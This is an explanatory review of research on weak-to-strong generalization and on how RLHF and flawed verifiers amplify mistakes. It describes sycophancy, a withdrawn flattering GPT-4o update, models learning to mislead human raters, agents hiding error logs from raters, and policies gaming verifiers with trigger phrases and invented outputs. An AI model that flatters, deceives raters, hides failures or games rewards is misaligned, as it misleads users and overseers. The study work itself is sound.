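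The coin flips show how much the gain depends on whether the student can represent the truth. The misfit is 1 in both situations, but the gain is −1 in one and 3 in the other. Charikar and colleagues extend their result to students that can nearly represent the truth, adding a correction that grows with the square root of the shortfall, but developers cannot measure that shortfall from unlabelled data. The convexity assumption holds when developers train only a final linear layer on fixed activations, and generally fails when they fine-tune a whole network.

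### Students that could copy the mistakes but don't

In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, although the formulas seem to imply that they should copy more. As a student becomes able to represent more functions, A shrinks, but the student can also represent a larger share of the supervisor's error. A student that could represent every function would have no misfit and would reproduce its supervisor exactly. Large language models can fit almost any set of labels, so something other than limited capacity must have kept the larger students from copying more mistakes.

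One possible explanation is how long the student trains. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple networks in which only the last layer learns. The supervisor is a small network that fits the truth as well as its size allows, so its errors come only from its size. The student is a vastly larger network that starts from zero and trains on the supervisor's answers. Each pattern in those answers has a learning speed ψ, and by time t the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of it.

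Suppose the truth is a pattern with speed 1 and the supervisor's error is a pattern with speed 0.01. At time 5, the student has learned 99% of the truth and 5% of the error. At time 500, it has learned practically all of the truth and 99% of the error. If training never stops, the student's error equals the supervisor's. Stopping early therefore filters out mistakes that are slow to learn, but not mistakes that the student learns as quickly as the truth. This may be why students copied mistakes on the longest prompts so soon.

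Oliveira and Paquette also find a limit to the improvement. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the student's error can't be smaller than the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's could fall to 0.01 at best. When the truth consists of patterns of a single complexity, stopping training at the right time can bring the student's error within a constant factor of this limit. When the truth mixes simple and complex patterns, each kind may need a different stopping time, and the improvement can be smaller. These results are for formulas that approximate the networks. The formulas closely match simulations, but the researchers have not proved them exact.

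*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports a similar result for a network whose features change during training. With enough data, the student at some point in training gives the true label for every training example, including those the supervisor labelled wrongly.

A penalty on large weights can have a similar effect to stopping early. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a supervisor trained on noisy data with too weak a penalty, so it fits some of the noise. A student trained with its own penalty shrinks the supervisor's weights again and can remove part of that noise. If the supervisor's penalty was at or above the best level, a student with the same type of penalty can't do better than the supervisor. If it was too weak and the student has more examples than features, any sufficiently small penalty helps. With fewer examples than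 features, the student's penalty has to fall within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works. A student whose penalty suits the task better, because it shrinks the weights on irrelevant features most, can outperform even a well-tuned supervisor.

Penalties also complicate the formula for copied error, because a student that shrinks its answers is wrong even with perfect labels. Li and Cai give the extreme example of a student that always halves what it learns. If the true answer is 1, the student answers 0.5 when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor mistakenly labels it 2, the two errors cancel and the student correctly answers 1.

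### Can a student improve with no advantage at all?

In most of these explanations, the student has something that the supervisor lacks, such as more features, a better penalty or a well-chosen stopping time. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a student can improve without any of these. In its main example, the supervisor and student are the same kind of linear model, with the same number of weights, p. Both train without a penalty until they fit their data perfectly. The supervisor learns from noisy examples, and the student learns from m new inputs that the supervisor has labelled.

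If the number of labels, m, is at least the number of weights, p, the student can work out all the supervisor's weights and copies them exactly. With fewer labels, it recovers only part of the supervisor's solution. If p is 1,000 and m is 300, for example, it keeps an average of 30% across all directions, with more in directions where the inputs vary a lot and less in the others. The student loses some of the truth along with some of the noise, and it improves when most of what it loses is noise.

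Whether the student outperforms its supervisor depends on how unevenly the inputs vary. If they vary equally in all directions, the student loses truth and noise in the same proportion and doesn't improve. Zeinalpour and Najafi examine inputs whose variance in the i-th direction falls as i^(−α). When α is between 1 and 2 and p is very large, the student outperforms the supervisor for any fixed ratio m/p below 1. When α is between 2 and about 2.4, m must also be above a threshold.

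In a second model, the student has more features than the supervisor. Too many labels can still remove the improvement if the number of labels limits the student, but more labels help if the limit is the number of features.

The effect of extra labels therefore depends on the kind of mistake. If the mistakes are random label flips, more labels make the student more accurate. But when the noise is already part of the supervisor's solution, every label the supervisor produces is consistent with that solution, and more labels can bring the student closer to copying it. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding supervisor-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable. This result fits Zeinalpour and Najafi's explanation, but longer training could also explain it, since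 more examples usually mean more training.

### Correction by neighbouring examples

The explanations so far treat mistakes as patterns in a space of functions. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) focuses instead on which examples the supervisor gets wrong and which similar examples surround them. Two examples are neighbours if, for instance, one is a paraphrase of the other. Suppose a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, and the student tends to give neighbours the same answer. To copy the mistake, the student would also have to get the neighbours wrong, which would fit the labels worse overall. The student that fits the labels best therefore gives the mislabelled example its correct answer.

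To make this precise, Lang and colleagues take all the labelled examples with the same true answer. Let α be the supervisor's error rate on them, and let c measure how thoroughly correct and incorrect labels are mixed among neighbours. A sufficiently large set containing a share x of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours that make up more than c·x of the incorrectly labelled ones. If the student gives every example the same answer as all its neighbours, then, under some further conditions,

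student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

If the supervisor's error rate α is 20%, c = 0.8 and the student disagrees with 18% of the labels, the student's error is at most 18% − 4% = 14%, below the supervisor's 20%. With c = 0.3, the bound rises to 29% and no longer guarantees an improvement. The bound has an extra term for students that sometimes give neighbours different answers.

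One test of the idea used film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label otherwise. The student was a linear classifier that used a pretrained language model's representation of the text. Among the negative reviews the rule covered, it mislabelled 11%, but the student mislabelled only 4%. Among the positive reviews, the rule mislabelled 33% and the student 35%. The measured mixing was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, and the theory had predicted an improvement only for the negative ones.

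So the same student corrected one kind of supervisor mistake and copied another. The student's accuracy figures are from the worst of five training runs, and the researchers could only estimate the mixing, using paraphrases written by other models. But the experiment shows that a single average can hide opposite results for different groups.

The student needed its pretrained representation to learn more than the rule. A student that only counted words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the rule perfectly. The pretrained representation placed reviews with similar meanings close together, so the student also learned from the rest of the text. On reviews that contained neither word, which the rule left unlabeled, it was wrong on 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones.

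*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) suggests where such helpful neighbours come from. Some examples contain both an easy pattern that the supervisor can recognise and a harder one that only the student can. The supervisor labels these examples correctly using the easy pattern, and the student learns from them what the hard pattern means. The student can then answer questions that the supervisor gets wrong because they contain only the hard pattern.

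Lang and colleagues assume that the supervisor is wrong less than half the time within each group. The invented supervisor from earlier, which accepts 60 of the 100 false claims that contain exact percentages, breaks this assumption if those claims are mainly neighbours of each other. Most of a correctly labelled claim's neighbours would then have wrong labels, and the student's tendency to treat similar claims alike would spread the mistake.

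### Knowledge from pretraining

A student may also filter out mistakes because it already knows much of the answer. Moniri and Hassani study a task with an easy part specific to that task and a hard part common to many tasks. The supervisor can learn only the easy part. The student learns the easy part from the supervisor's labels and keeps its knowledge of the hard part from pretraining. They assume that the student knows the hard part exactly before it trains on the labels, and they analyse only one step of that training.

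*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. The student is a small network that learns to score answers. Pretraining has roughly narrowed the search for each task's relevant feature to s of d dimensions, but has not identified the feature. The student can find it with a number of examples that grows as s^(3/2), regardless of d. With s = 100 and d = 10,000, s^(3/2) is 1,000, though the result leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The student also keeps the features it had learned for other tasks if it uses enough of its units for them.

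This is good evidence that weak labels mainly determine which of its existing abilities a student uses, but it is weaker evidence about mistakes. The guarantee holds only up to a level of accuracy that depends partly on the supervisor's own errors, so the theory better explains how a student can learn efficiently from a slightly wrong supervisor than how the student becomes more accurate. Awano and Suzuki also assume that the supervisor has already found the right feature almost exactly. A supervisor that had learned to reward length instead of accuracy would not meet that condition.

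### What the simplified models leave out

Li and Cai's formulas apply to students that learn linearly, with the same training settings for every supervisor, and all their experiments use synthetic data. When developers fine-tune a whole language model, its features change as it learns, so there is no fixed set of representable functions for calculating Pe. However, Burns and colleagues found similar trends with linear probes and full fine-tuning, which is some reason to think the linear case is informative. Most of the theories also assume a fixed source of questions, but in reinforcement learning the model's own answers determine which of the supervisor's mistakes come up.

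Few of the results concern yes/no answers, but Wu and Sahai analyse classification in a simplified model where the supervisor's labels are barely better than random guesses. The student can still become almost perfect, or it can do no better than random guessing, depending on the structure of the data.

For yes/no questions, a student can have a lower squared error than its supervisor and still get more answers wrong. The earlier example of 100 false claims with exact percentages shows this if "true" is coded as +1 and "false" as −1. The supervisor calls 60 of the claims true, and each mistake has a squared error of 4, so the supervisor's average squared error is 2.4. If the student can't tell which claims the supervisor will accept, its best fit is the average label, +0.2, for all 100. Its squared error is then 1.2² = 1.44, which is 40% lower than the supervisor's. But +0.2 counts as "true",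 so the student accepts all 100 false claims.

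## When does training on human preferences amplify a mistake?

A student trained on labels learns from whatever mistakes the supervisor made on a fixed set of questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy writes its own answers, and training makes those that the reward model scores highly more common. An answer may score highly because it is good, or because the raters whose comparisons trained the reward model tend to overrate answers of that kind. Training reinforces the answer in either case, so it can turn a slight bias among raters into something the policy does nearly every time.

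### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose two answers to a question are equally good, but one flatters the user, and raters pick the flattering one 62% of the time. Unbiased raters would pick each half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that best fits the biased raters' choices is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5 points in favour of flattery.

With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, training maximises

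average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(y) is the policy's probability of writing answer y, and π₀(y) is the starting model's. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models match and grows as they differ more. β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from answer B to answer A gains nothing. The extra reward, r_A − r_B, must therefore equal the extra penalty, which is β times the difference between ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) and ln(π(B)/π₀(B)). Solving for the probabilities gives

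π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With the KL penalty β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 in favor of the flattering answer multiplies the odds of that answer by e^5, or about 148. If the starting model flattered users 10% of the time, the trained model flatters them about 94% of the time. A larger β weakens the effect.

| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Share of flattering answers, from 10% |
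|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | over 99.9% |

Flattery becomes more common at every value of β, but it is more common than in the raters' own choices only in the last two rows. The values of β mean little by themselves, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The formula gives the result of training to completion, which real training runs only approximate.

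If raters had picked the flattering answer 38% of the time instead of 62%, the same training with β at 0.1 would have cut the share of flattering answers from 10% to less than 0.1%. So optimization can nearly eliminate a mistake that raters favour in a minority of comparisons, but can make it almost universal if they favour it in a majority.

### Rare answers with very high scores

When only two answers are possible, training shifts the model toward the one raters prefer. A real model can write many different answers, and a few unusual ones can affect the result more than the average answer does. Suppose a user states a false belief, which the model endorses 10% of the time before training. Answers that correct the belief all score 1. Answers that endorse it usually score 0, but one in a hundred cites an invented statistic that raters find convincing, and scores 3.

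Responses that endorse the belief score only 0.03 on average, so light training discourages them. With β at 1, their share falls from 10% to about 5%. But with β at 0.25, their share rises to 77%, and nearly all of them include the invented statistic. With β at 0.1, their share is close to 100%. A developer who tested the policy after light training would conclude that the reward model was working.

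Best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, behaves the same way. The model includes the invented statistic in only one answer in a thousand. If it writes ten answers, the chance that at least one contains the statistic is 1%, so the user almost always gets a correction. With 1,000 answers, the chance is 63%.

Researchers call this reward-model overoptimization. As training pushes harder on the score, the score keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to measure stops improving or gets worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact condition under the KL penalty. A type of answer becomes more common on a prompt if its average value of exp(r/β) is higher than that of the other answers. When β is large, this is nearly the same as comparing average rewards. As β shrinks, the highest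 scores dominate. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a larger value means stronger optimization.)

The effect also depends on the starting model. If it flattered users in only 1 of 10,000 answers, multiplying the odds by 148 would raise the rate to 1.5%. A model that rarely gives a wrong answer before this training therefore has some protection, although strong enough optimization can overcome it.

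### Do raters prefer agreement to truth?

The best-studied mistake is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as by endorsing a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its cause in the helpful part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and then predicted the human choices from those features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

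No single feature changed the chance of a reply being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. In the flattery example, an effect of that size, a 56% preference for the flattering answer, would raise the share of flattering answers from 10% to about 55% with β at 0.1. In real training many features compete, so the result is harder to predict.

Sharma and colleagues saw this amplification when they optimized answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained increasingly tailored its feedback to what users said they liked, and more often repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But with best-of-N sampling from another model, the selected answers were less likely to repeat such mistakes or to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested.

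The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model on convincing replies that endorsed them. It scored these replies above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable on harder misconceptions, even though they did not hold the beliefs themselves and were only judging someone else's conversation. The tests were demanding because the researchers had selected each endorsing reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096.

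Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap directly. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As the gap predicted, increasing N in best-of-N sampling raised sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism. It also means an average over all prompts could show no change while the model got worse on a third of them.

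Agreeing replies can earn a lower average reward than disagreeing ones even if raters choose them more often. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. The average reward for agreeing is then about 0.1 points lower, because the Bradley–Terry model turns the 1% rate into a very large reward gap in favor of disagreeing.

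Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suggest that shared misconceptions should have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as in HH-RLHF, but they have not tested this. If they are right, having someone else rate the replies would reduce that effect, but it would not remove a preference for replies that sound supportive.

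### How much sycophancy comes from preference training?

Sycophancy has sources other than preference training. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Two recent studies followed open models through each stage of training.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three model families with three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The models' scores after supervised fine-tuning were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points on agreement with users' opinions, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't use human preferences.

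These results don't rule out human raters' bias as a cause. Much of the fine-tuning data came from stronger models that had themselves had preference training, and that data may have passed the bias on. In all three families, the preferred replies in the comparison data also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. All three used DPO or a close variant, which learns from a fixed set of answers, so they are a weak test of what happens when a policy searches for new answers that score well.

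The answer also depends on what counts as sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models. Every base model already shifted towards an answer suggested by someone in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every later version dropped them more often than its base model did.

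The models showed this readiness to back down after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in one model family, while in another it grew at every stage. Yao and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues, which found that most of the growth occurred during preference training. Preference training can amplify sycophancy, but whether it does seems to depend on the data and the rest of the training process.

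### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

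OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. These ratings also come from the person who asked the question, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings given in this situation are the most prone to bias.

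The policy responds to the sum of all the rewards in the formula. If one signal penalises flattery by 0.6 points and another rewards it by 0.5, training makes flattery rarer. If the first signal's weight is then halved, flattery has a net advantage of 0.2 points, so training makes it more common even though the raters' bias hasn't changed.

The tests before release had the same weakness as the reward. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because of the users' response. Users' approval had helped train the model, so it was poor evidence that the training had worked. This account is OpenAI's own, and the company did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs ratings.

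### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

Flattery is fairly easy to notice once someone looks for it, so it would be worse if training made a model's wrong answers harder to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The raters judged whether each output was correct, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. They had three minutes for each argument, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run and test.

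For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They did this to imitate raters, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

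| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, although the models were hardly more accurate. In the first row, the raters' judgments were then less accurate than a coin toss. Raters used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so they had not become lazier.

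The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. One argument included invented economic statistics, which a rater cited as a reason to agree. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. The researchers therefore attributed the misleading answers to the flawed rewards.

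Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this effect came from bugs. The code cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. The policy usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so the policy had almost no way to raise its score except by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

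The researchers then repeated the training, but only for the questions with the Chatbot Arena-style reward. They gave the policy and the reward model the whole passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original failure in this setting, but one of their tests counts against that. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the new model or the reasoning step must have made some difference. They also counted a run as a failure only if accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues were worried about models that become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and that could include a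 model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat. Only human raters could show whether such a model had become more convincing, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

The original researchers replied that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They still describe the deception as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended. The critics point out that the paper mentions neither choice, and that judges in the earlier work it drew on had other help checking the arguments.

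The finding that these particular models' wrong answers fooled more people after training still stands. The experiment no longer supports the broader claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, at least for the question task, because a competent developer would normally give the model the text the questions are about. The criticisms weaken the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics did not rerun that task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. However, the programming result depends on a reward based on two easy tests, so it is closer to a case of a faulty verifier than of biased human preferences.

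### Raters who see only part of the work

The reward model in that experiment was not given the passage, so it could only score an argument on whether it sounded right. Human raters are often in a similar position. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands and read dozens of web pages, while the rater sees a short report or a log.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this question mathematically. Its main example is an agent that installs software and can add a short instruction to a command to hide its error messages. The rater sees only the log. If the log shows an error, the rater knows that the installation failed. If it shows nothing, the agent may have hidden a failure or may never have tried to install the software.

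Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the rater, a hidden one is worth −6 because the user won't know that anything needs fixing, and not trying is worth 0. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is a probability p that it hides a failure will value it at −6p on average, which is better than −5 unless p is above 83%. A moderately suspicious rater will therefore still prefer the hidden failure to the visible one, and the policy learns to hide its errors. The rater makes this mistake because of what the log leaves out, not because of carelessness or a taste for flattery. The mistake is systematic because the agent controls what goes into the log.

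Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The trained policy makes raters overestimate its results more than the best possible policy does, and gains approval by doing so. Raters can also be too suspicious. If they assume that an empty log means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to prove it did the work by printing long logs that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

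The paper proves that if the same events always produce the same log, at least one of these two problems must occur whenever the policy that looks best to raters is not actually the best. The proof assumes that raters judge each log by its expected value given their beliefs, and that developers train on those judgements as if raters had seen everything. DPO is also affected because it learns from the same comparisons. The experiments are small simulations with artificial raters, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how often these problems occur in real agents.

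If developers knew what raters believed when they saw each log, they could account for those beliefs. In the simulations, doing so produced the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the comparisons did not contain enough information, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent first switched off error messages. No number of comparisons between logs can show that the rater would object to one behavior but not the other.

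## What happens when the answer key, test or rubric behind a reward is wrong?

The rater in the software example judged a log that the agent could edit. For mathematics and code, developers can avoid that problem by using a verifier, which flattery doesn't affect either. But people or models write the verifier's answer keys and tests, and their mistakes lead to false positives (wrong answers accepted) and false negatives (right answers rejected). The damage depends partly on how often these errors occur, but more on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

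### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Developers who train with verifiers usually use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Each answer then receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose two answers out of eight are right. With a perfect verifier, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If the verifier also accepts one of the wrong answers, all three accepted answers have an advantage of about +1.3, so training reinforces the mistake as strongly as the right answers. If the verifier accepts or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the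 policy learns nothing from the question.

Now suppose the verifier accepts any wrong answer with probability a and rejects any right answer with probability b, whatever else the answer contains. A right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is the strength of the signal:

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, right answers receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong answers 0.2, so J, the difference between them, is 0.5. Subtracting the group's mean reward lowers both averages equally, so J doesn't change.

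Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect on training in *Rate or Fate?*. In large groups, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For a policy that is right half the time, this gap is 2 with a perfect verifier and about 1 when J is 0.5, so training at that J needs roughly twice as many steps. If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information about correctness and the policy drifts. If J is negative, wrong answers receive higher rewards on average than right ones and the policy gets worse. In their equations, any positive J eventually leads to perfect accuracy, so noise that leaves J positive affects only the speed of training.

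To test the effect of incorrect rewards, researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs and flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at random. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
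| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction each time. But the runs lasted only 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether the noisy ones would have caught up.

False positives also did more damage than false negatives at the same J, probably in part because of the division by σ. At the start of training, the verifier with 70% false negatives accepts about 4% of answers, while the one with 70% false positives accepts about 74%. Rewards vary less with the first verifier, so dividing by σ enlarges the same J more. This difference is smaller in the groups of eight that the researchers used than in very large groups.

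### When J stops predicting the outcome

Even when errors are purely random, J alone does not determine how well training works. If the policy never produces a right answer to a question, training has no right answer to reinforce. And with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, errors that would otherwise only slow training can permanently lower accuracy. Training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(J/β), according to the previous section's formula for KL-penalised training without the division by σ. With β at 0.1, a policy that starts at 10% accuracy ends above 99.9% if the verifier is perfect but at about 94% if J is 0.5, and longer training would not close that gap.

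The more serious limit is the assumption that errors do not depend on what the answer contains. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports one comparison on competition mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.9. A language model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.5. Judging by J alone, training with either verifier should reach the same result, at different speeds. However, rule-based checkers mostly reject answers in an unexpected format, and model verifiers can accept an answer because of a stock phrase, so a policy can learn to avoid those formats or use those phrases.

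### Planting mistakes in an arithmetic checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such systematic errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always calculate. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. Each model wrote four answers to each sum, and no sum was repeated during its training. One verifier was always right, and each of the others was designed to make one kind of mistake. The table shows accuracy on new sums after training. Before training, accuracy was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

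| Planted mistake | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
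| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random mistakes and the layout rule mostly delayed learning. Under the layout rule, the policy dropped the layout that the verifier rejected and then learned arithmetic as usual. However, one of the "delayed" runs was still well short at the end, with OLMo reaching only 80.0% when the verifier rejected half of its right answers.

Because the verifier accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every answer by about step 50. Rewards within each group then barely differed, so learning stalled while many of the answers were still wrong.

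The two trigger words had very different effects because they led to different kinds of answers. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. The reward gave little further push toward correct answers, so this policy's accuracy also levelled off. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote Python code followed by an invented output, and in one example answered −33.05 when the correct answer was 79.637. Such answers always earned the full reward, while ordinary arithmetic earned it only when the result was right, so training replaced the arithmetic with code and accuracy collapsed.

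J measured before training does not predict this. A verifier that accepts wrong answers only when they contain a rare word makes few mistakes at first, so J starts close to 1. Training can also recover when J starts close to zero. In another test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at the start included nearly all the right ones. Training was slow at first but then recovered. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by repeating English words.

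A verifier that makes fewer mistakes can train a less accurate policy. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted near misses and changed it to accept them only above the right answer, or only below it. Both versions accepted fewer wrong answers than the original, but the policies trained with them were less accurate, especially OLMo. This is probably because errors on both sides roughly balance, while errors on one side push the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

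### What a trigger brings with it

To explain why some triggers cause a plateau and others a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would receive from a perfect verifier. Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time overall, so the standard deviation of a perfect verifier's rewards is 0.4. If answers containing some phrase are right 40% of the time, the phrase has a conditional advantage of (0.4 − 0.2)/0.4 = +0.5. If they are right only 10% of the time, it is −0.25.

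The researchers then chose 51 three-word phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's outputs and trained a separate model for each phrase, using a verifier that accepted any output containing it. The four examples below show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
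| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that tended to appear alongside good arithmetic became more common as the policy improved, and accuracy then levelled off because the verifier accepted every answer. Phrases that tended to appear alongside bad answers did harm only if they were fairly common at the start. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions endlessly. The model rewarded for "let me verify" apparently learned to do the sums before it had used the phrase often enough to benefit from it, and the phrase disappeared. The experiment doesn't show exactly how common a phrase must be at the start to do harm, because it had only one run per phrase and covered a narrow range of frequencies.

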